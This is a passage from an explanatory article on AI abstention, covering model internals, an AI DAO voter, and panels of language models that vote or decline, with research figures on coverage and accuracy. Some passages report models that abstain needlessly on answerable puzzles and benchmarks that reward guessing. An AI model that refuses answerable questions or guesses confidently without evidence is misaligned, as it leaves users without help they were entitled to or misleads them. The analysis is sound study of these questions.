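| With the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| After training on one puzzle | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The model must already have been able to detect missing information in history and science, since ten training steps on one puzzle can't have taught it to do so. The training changed how it acted on what it detected. Training on a version of the puzzle that included the missing rate did not improve the model's performance on unanswerable questions.

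The last two rows also show a trade-off, since training raised the score by 11 points on unanswerable questions but lowered it by 3 points on answerable ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common each kind of question is and on the penalty for a wrong answer, so a low rate of unjustified answers doesn't by itself show that a model is well adjusted.

### Inside the model

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap between detection and action inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes the first word of a reply, it gives every possible first word a score. They took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an admission such as "Don't know". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched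 whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

This margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones (11% to 41%, depending on the model).

The researchers then searched for the components of each model that affect the margin most, and found that a small fraction, typically about 5%, causally affects it. The components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

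Moderately strengthening the late components reduced unjustified answers from about 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but raised unjustified abstentions from 32% to about 42% of answerable ones. The same trade-off occurs when a voter requires more certainty before choosing yes or no but her judgement doesn't improve. A small program that read the same components and made the decision itself did better on both counts. It was right 81% of the time, 12 points more than the models' own leanings, and it cut unjustified abstentions from 32% to 13%. The components therefore contained more information than the models used.

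Ling and colleagues also traced their effect to a model's later layers, but in their study the push towards "Unknown" was too strong on puzzles that had answers. Models can err in either direction, so a designer who wants fewer wrong answers can't simply encourage abstention everywhere. When "Unknown" is already among the answer options, models may abstain too much.

### An AI voter that had to choose

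Unlike a test question, a proposal to spend money may have no right answer. Some researchers have nonetheless built models to vote on such proposals. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested one on 3,382 past proposals from eight decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that govern a blockchain project through votes weighted by tokens, as on the Cosmos Hub. The program read each proposal, the forum discussion, similar past proposals and the votes so far, then recommended a vote, which did not count in the real decision.

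The model was instructed to choose exactly one of the listed options, the one that would "maximize the organization's long-term growth". It could therefore abstain only if the ballot listed "Abstain". It had no way to report that there was too little evidence, or that the vote should be postponed.

The person who writes a DAO proposal largely decides whether its ballot lists "Abstain". *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) examined 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, the voting platform where DAO-AI's proposals also came from. Only 7% used the platform's standard ballot of Yes, No and Abstain. On another 86%, voters picked one option from a list written by the proposal's author.

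DAO-AI could choose "Abstain" but had little reason to. Its instructions required it to assume that its recommendation could change the result, and abstaining helps an organisation grow only if the other voters are better informed. The instructions did not require it to consider whether they were.

DAO-AI's choice matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Capponi and colleagues take this as support for using such a program as a representative. The comparison is less favourable than it looks, partly because most of the votes were lopsided, with an average of 94% of the voting power behind the winning option. Balietti and colleagues also found that the first option on the list received 70% of the voting power on average, so a voter who always picked it would often match the outcome too.

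The other reason is the scoring, which measures a human voter's agreement as the share of her votes that went to the winning option. Unless "Abstain" won, every abstention counted as disagreement. A member who abstained because she knew nothing about a proposal lost a point, while a program that always took a side had a good chance of gaining one. Kalai and colleagues found the same fault in benchmarks.

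In the 156 closest votes, DAO-AI matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. The winning options in these votes had 37% of the voting power on average. Most of the ballots offered For and Against, some with Abstain as well, and the winner of a two-way contest has at least half. Unless the voting records are incomplete, many members must have abstained in the votes that DAO-AI matched least often.

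### Whose doubt does an abstention express?

DAO-AI judged what would be good for an organisation. A model can also try to vote as a particular person would, either as their delegate or as a simulated survey respondent. It then has to distinguish its own uncertainty about the question from a prediction that the person would abstain.

A delegate should vote yes on a change in fees if it knows that the member always follows a colleague who has voted yes, even if it has no idea whether the change is wise. If it knows that the member never votes on grants to her own employer, it should abstain on such a grant with full confidence, even when it is certain that the grant is worthwhile. The delegate's opinion of the proposal doesn't matter in either case.

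A simulation of a whole membership can go wrong even when the model's predictions are accurate. Suppose that for each of 1,000 members, a model gives a 45% chance of yes, a 25% chance of no and a 30% chance of abstaining. The simulated result depends on how a program turns these figures into ballots:

| Method | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take each member's likeliest answer | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
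| Draw each answer at random with the predicted chances | about 450 | about 250 | about 300 |
| Abstain if no answer is at least 50% likely | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Only the second method reproduces the members' mix of choices. The first removes all abstentions because abstaining is no member's most likely choice. The third treats the model's doubt about each member as the member's own. The choice of method can also change the result. A proposal that needs yes votes from more than half of all members would pass under the first method and fail under the second.

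Drawing at random would be a poor method for a delegate with one real vote, since the delegate would sometimes vote no on behalf of a supporter. When its prediction is this uncertain, the delegate should ask the member. Whether asking is worth the trouble again depends on the value of waiting, and the delegate can ask as long as the vote is open. If the member doesn't reply in time, an abstention may be the least harmful choice, but it will look the same in the record as one she wanted. ICANN's rule that councillors must give a reason for abstaining would solve this problem for AI delegates too.

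The same distinction matters when researchers judge a simulation by its abstention rate. If 30% of real respondents and 30% of simulated ones say "don't know", the match could be an accident of wording, since mentioning "I abstain" was enough to raise the rate from 4% to 54% in Moon's study. A better test would check whether the model predicts "don't know" for the same people who chose it, and whether those predictions stay the same when researchers rephrase the prompt without changing the description of the person.

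## Panels of language models that may return no answer

A program can ask several language models the same question and count their answers as votes. To let the panel decline to answer, the program can either accept "unsure" as a vote or require every model to answer and return no answer when too few of them agree.

### Two ways to decline

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so a majority is right 89.6% of the time.

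If the panel answers only when all three models agree, it answers when all are right (0.512) or all are wrong (0.2³ = 0.008). Its *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, is 52%, and it is right on 0.512 ÷ 0.52 = 98.5% of those. On the other 48%, the panel splits two to one, and the majority is right 80% of the time. This is no better than a single model, because two opposing votes cancel and leave only one.

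Suppose that each model answers every question and is right on 80% of them, but guesses on one question in five and gets half of those right. If it marks "unsure" instead of guessing, it is right on 70% of all questions, wrong on 10% and unsure on 20%.

The panel also needs a rule for whether unsure ballots count toward the total number of votes. If one model votes yes and two are unsure, the panel answers yes if the total excludes unsure ballots and gives no answer if it includes them.

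| Ballot | The panel answers if | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | a majority agrees | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Must answer | all three agree | 51.2% | 0.8% | 48.0% | 98.5% |
| May be unsure | a majority of those taking a side agrees | 86.8% | 4.0% | 9.2% | 95.6% |
| May be unsure | a majority of all three agrees | 78.4% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 96.6% |
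| May be unsure | all those taking a side agree | 72.1% | 1.9% | 26.0% | 97.4% |
| May be unsure | all three take the same side | 34.3% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 99.7% |

A majority of the models taking a side makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the forced majority, and its share of right answers is less than three percentage points lower. The choice of base matters most under unanimity, where counting unsure ballots in the base cuts coverage from 74% to 34%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the models always detect when they are guessing.

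Some systems include abstainers in the total when setting the number of votes required. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) describes a classifier with nine voters, in three branches of three, that assigns a label if five voters name it. If one branch abstains, five of the other six voters must still agree, although four would be a majority of those six.

### Raising the threshold

When every model on a panel must answer, the panel's threshold for returning an answer can be anything from a simple lead to unanimity. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, using panels of many copies of one model. Each panel returns an answer only if enough copies agree on it and no other answer has as many votes.

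Their theory distinguishes two ways a question can be hard. *Bewilderment*, η, is the probability that a copy gives one of many scattered wrong answers. *Deceptiveness*, δ, is the probability that a copy picks the most tempting wrong answer over the right one, given that it avoids the scattered ones. A copy is therefore right with probability (1 − η)(1 − δ) and gives the tempting wrong answer with probability (1 − η)δ.

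The table shows what this means for three copies that must all agree. As in the theory, scattered wrong answers never produce agreement.

| Deceptiveness | Bewilderment | One copy is right | Panel answers | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 80% | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% | 6.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 40% | 28% | 23% |

A single copy is right equally often in the last two rows, but bewildered copies rarely agree, so their panel usually returns no answer. Deceived copies agree on the wrong answer, which makes their panel's answers less reliable than a single copy's. With very many copies, the leading answer is almost certain to be right if δ is below one half and almost certain to be wrong if it is above.

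For their experiments, Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues gave 50 copies of Llama 3 70B multiplication problems and longer arithmetic expressions. They also had copies of a smaller Llama model extract three facts from 500 reports on heart patients. Stricter thresholds made the answers more trustworthy on every task:

| Task | Answers right, before | Answers right, with strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|
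| Multiplication | 61% | 88% |
| Longer expressions | 48% | 65% |
| Heart's pumping capacity | 94% | 98% |
| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 85% | 94% |
| Leakage of the mitral valve | 70% | 93% |

They call the loss of coverage "relatively modest", but these figures imply a minimum loss, because a stricter threshold can't add right answers. On multiplication, the panel could be right on at most about 61% of all questions. If 88% of its answers are right, it answers at most 0.61 ÷ 0.88 = 69% of the questions and leaves at least 31% unanswered. The same calculation gives a loss of at least 26% for the longer expressions and at least 20% for valve leakage, where voting without a strict threshold was right 74% of the time. The loss for pumping capacity could be as small as 4%.

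When a panel is divided, the program can also defer the decision and collect more answers. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) describes a program that keeps drawing answers until the leading one is very likely to be the models' most common answer, or until it reaches a limit. This settles close votes without a person's help. But if δ is 0.6, more draws only increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

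### Three models on 1,189 market questions

Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* is the most detailed test of when to trust such a panel. Kota gave three models 1,189 settled questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text and GPT-4o in its results. For each question, all three read the same search results, answered yes or no, and stated their confidence.

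The models could not answer "unsure" or "too early". If one of the three models failed to respond and the other two disagreed, the result was "no", so a technical fault could determine the answer.

Individually, the models answered 81% to 82% of the questions correctly. A majority vote raised accuracy to 82.9%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 83.4%. Agreement among the models was a much better guide to which answers to trust. In the table, a panel is confident if its members' average stated confidence was above the median of 0.91.

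| Panel | Questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and confident | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, less confident | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split, confident | 46 | 56.5% |
| Split, less confident | 165 | 58.2% |

The first row covers 47% of the questions. Kota chose the cut-off using the same questions, so the cut-off might do slightly worse on new ones. When the panel was split, stated confidence gave no useful information, and the majority was right about 58% of the time. Always answering no would have been right on 59% of the whole set.

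In another version, the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers before the final vote. That panel was right only 76% of the time. Kota attributes the drop to confidently wrong models persuading the others, but the paper's counts don't support this. Only 88 of the 3,567 individual answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two right answers, whereas the panel lost about 80. Debate doesn't seem to have helped, but the models in this version must have been less accurate before they saw each other's reasoning, perhaps because the prompts differed.

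### What agreement proves

If the three models had made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 91% of the time. Kota measured how much their errors overlapped, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. The three pairs of models scored between 0.53 and 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

A formula from Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, shows what such correlations do to unanimity. It assumes that questions vary in difficulty for all the models at once. The probability that all *M* models agree on the same wrong answer is then *s*ᴹ multiplied by

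((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*) for each *j* from 0 to *M* − 1, where *k* = 1/ρ − 1.

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the average correlation of their errors, and *s* is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the common wrong answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *s* = 1.

For Kota's panel, *a* is 0.82 and ρ averages 0.6, so *k* is 2/3. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.672 × 0.795 = 9.6%. The panel was in fact unanimously wrong on 114 questions, which is also 9.6%. With independent errors, the figure would be 0.18³ = 0.6%. The same model of varying difficulty reproduces the panel's other results:

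| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 91.4% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Panel is unanimous | 55.7% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Right when unanimous | 99.0% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Right when split | 82.0% | 58.0% | 57.8% |

Correlated errors make unanimity more common and less informative. Adding more models of the same kind would not help much. By a standard formula for averages, *n* voters with correlation ρ carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and nine to about 1.6. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the effective number of judgments may be far below the size of the panel.

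In more than half of the majority vote's 203 mistakes, all three models gave the same wrong answer. Some of these mistakes came from missing evidence. The actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode in the current season of *Saturday Night Live*, but all three models said he had not, because none of the ten sources mentioned him. On another question, the sources contained only old forecasts of a stock index, and the models took the lack of actual prices as a sign that the index had not reached the stated level.

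Models also make unanimous errors because they share habits of interpretation. One question was whether a budget law would cut Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, by at least $800 billion. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models identified this but answered no, because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. In each of these cases "unsure" would have fit the evidence better, and Kota proposes adding it to the ballot.

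Agreement among answers from a single model can be even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from a small 8-billion-parameter model. On a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed 59% of the time, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On expert-level questions, all eight agreed 29% of the time, and 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. An agreement threshold can't filter out any of these errors, because all eight answers already agree.

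Wang and colleagues therefore tested the unanimous answers by searching for evidence against them and asking again. Across three sets of questions, the majority abandoned a wrong answer in 14% to 26.5% of cases and a right one in 3.3% to 5.5%. The search helps identify wrong answers, but it left most of them unchanged. They combined it with a check on whether the eight answers gave compatible reasons. Under the resulting rule, the panel answered about 55% of the unanimous exam questions and got 9% of those wrong.

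Agreement was also less reliable when it came later. When the eight answers in Wang and colleagues' study differed, the program retrieved more evidence and asked again, for up to eight rounds. The error rate was 13.4% for immediate agreement and 58.2% for agreement in the fourth round. In Kota's debates, the panel was right 80% of the time if the models agreed at the start and 57% if they agreed only after reading each other's reasoning. Harder questions take longer to settle, which explains part of the difference. But Wang and colleagues' program also told the model to converge, so late agreement was partly a result of that instruction.

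A designer can look for models that make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similar 38 models' replies were by how well a compression program could shorten them together, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Replies with a similar structure compress better together. Pairs of models with less similar replies tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

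When three matching answers were enough, the most diverse panels of five gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for other equally capable panels. When four answers had to match, the diverse panels answered fewer questions, and their answers were right no more often.

### Letting each model decline

The clearest comparison of ballots with and without an extra way to decline comes from fact-checking. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), three models judged 285 claims using the evidence supplied with each. According to the dataset's labels, 100 claims were supported or refuted, 150 had conflicting evidence and 35 had too little. One ballot offered "supports", "refutes" and "not enough evidence", and the other added "conflicting". "Not enough evidence" and "conflicting" are both undecidable answers here, because they describe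 the evidence and not the model's own doubt.

Xu's percentages give these counts:

| Ballot and rule | Took the right side | Took a side wrongly | Took no side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "conflicting", majority | 95 | 146 | 44 |
| With "conflicting", majority | 78 | 35 | 172 |
| With "conflicting", no side if any model chooses it | 67 | 20 | 198 |

Adding the option prevented 111 mistakes but also lost 17 right answers. The test favoured the option because it was the correct answer for more than half of the claims, and the prompt encouraged its use with detailed instructions and three examples.

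Even so, the panel with the fuller ballot took a side on 28 of the claims with conflicting evidence. Xu had complete votes for 27 of these. In 14, all three models took the same side. In the other 13, almost half, two models outvoted one that had correctly declined to take a side under majority rule. Letting a single "conflicting" vote block a decision, as a Discuss can in the IETF, would have prevented 15 mistakes in all, but also 11 right answers.

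In a separate test, Xu asked two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, whether the evidence pointed both ways. Among the conflicting cases where the models had taken a side, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 66% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62%. Allowing a model to return no answer therefore doesn't ensure that it will do so, even when it can recognise that the evidence conflicts.

A panel can also vote on whether a question has an answer. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), 13 models each answer a question about a radiology report or decline. A program then keeps a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 also answered, even if their answers differ. It never overrides a model that declined, so it can remove answers to unanswerable questions but can't correct needless abstentions.

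Needless abstentions discard information that a vote could have used. If three models like those Ling and colleagues studied had to answer the puzzles they had declined, and each was right 66% of the time with independent errors, their majority vote would be right 73% of the time. Correlated errors would reduce the gain, but a model that is unsure on its own may still help a panel.

One remedy is to give models feedback on their accuracy before the vote. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends the Condorcet jury theorem to voters who learn about their own reliability from practice questions and abstain if they aren't confident enough in it. Suppose a voter starts with no idea of its accuracy and gets three practice questions right and two wrong. It can then be about 65% sure that it is right more than half the time, so it votes if the rule requires 50% confidence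 and abstains if the rule requires 75%.

Karge counts only the votes cast, so abstainers are left out of the total. Karge tested the theorem in simulations, not on language models. It assumes that voters' errors are independent and that each voter is equally accurate on every question. The practice rounds can therefore remove a weak model from the panel, but they can't show which questions a good model should skip.

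### Who answers the rest

When the panel declines a question, someone else has to answer it or the default outcome applies. Kota proposes sending such questions to human arbitrators. This is only worthwhile if the arbitrators are right more often than the panel would have been on the same questions, which means more than 58% of the time on split votes and more than 75% on unanimous votes with lower confidence.

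If the arbitrators are right 95% of the time, sending them the 211 split votes would reduce the total number of mistakes from 203 to about 125, preventing about one mistake for every three questions referred. Sending them the 415 less confident unanimous votes as well would reduce the total to about 43, preventing about one mistake for every five of these additional questions. The 95% figure could be too high, because people may also find these questions harder than average. A human vote such as UMA's also takes days.

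The panel may also influence the people who review the questions it declines. Wang and colleagues propose sending a declined medical question to a clinician along with the opposing evidence and a record of any disagreement, but they haven't tested whether clinicians find this useful. They cite a randomised trial in which diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower among doctors who saw wrong suggestions from a language model. It may therefore be safer to let the clinician decide before seeing the answer the panel withheld.

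For some questions, a test is better than another opinion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a panel assessing a database change. The panel's members may all agree that engineers could safely undo the change while other programs are writing data, but an experiment could show whether they are right.

### Measuring a panel that declines

Accuracy on answered questions is a poor measure on its own, because a panel can raise it by answering only the easiest ones. Counting a missing answer as wrong is also misleading, because it rewards guessing. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models reading legal documents, does this when a panel fails to reach a majority, and most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed also reward guessing.

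A fairer comparison counts right, wrong and missing answers over the same set of questions and specifies the penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows scores for Kota's panel calculated this way, using the same rule as for single models and three different penalties.

| The panel answers if | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right when it answers | Score, penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
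|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a majority agrees | 986 | 203 | 0 | 82.9% | 783 | 377 | −841 |
| it is unanimous | 864 | 114 | 211 | 88.3% | 750 | 522 | −162 |
| it is unanimous and confident | 551 | 12 | 626 | 97.9% | 539 | 515 | 443 |

The strictest rule always has the highest accuracy on answered questions, but it has the best score only when the penalty for a mistake is very high. At a penalty of 1 the majority rule is best, and at a penalty of 3 simple unanimity is slightly ahead. These scores don't penalize missing answers. Deducting a tenth of a point for each referral would lower the strictest rule's score by about 63 points and simple unanimity's by about 21.

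High coverage isn't always desirable. In Xu's sample, 100 of the 285 claims had a side to take, so a perfect panel would have taken a side on 35% of the claims. The majority panel with the "conflicting" option did so on 40%, which was already too many.
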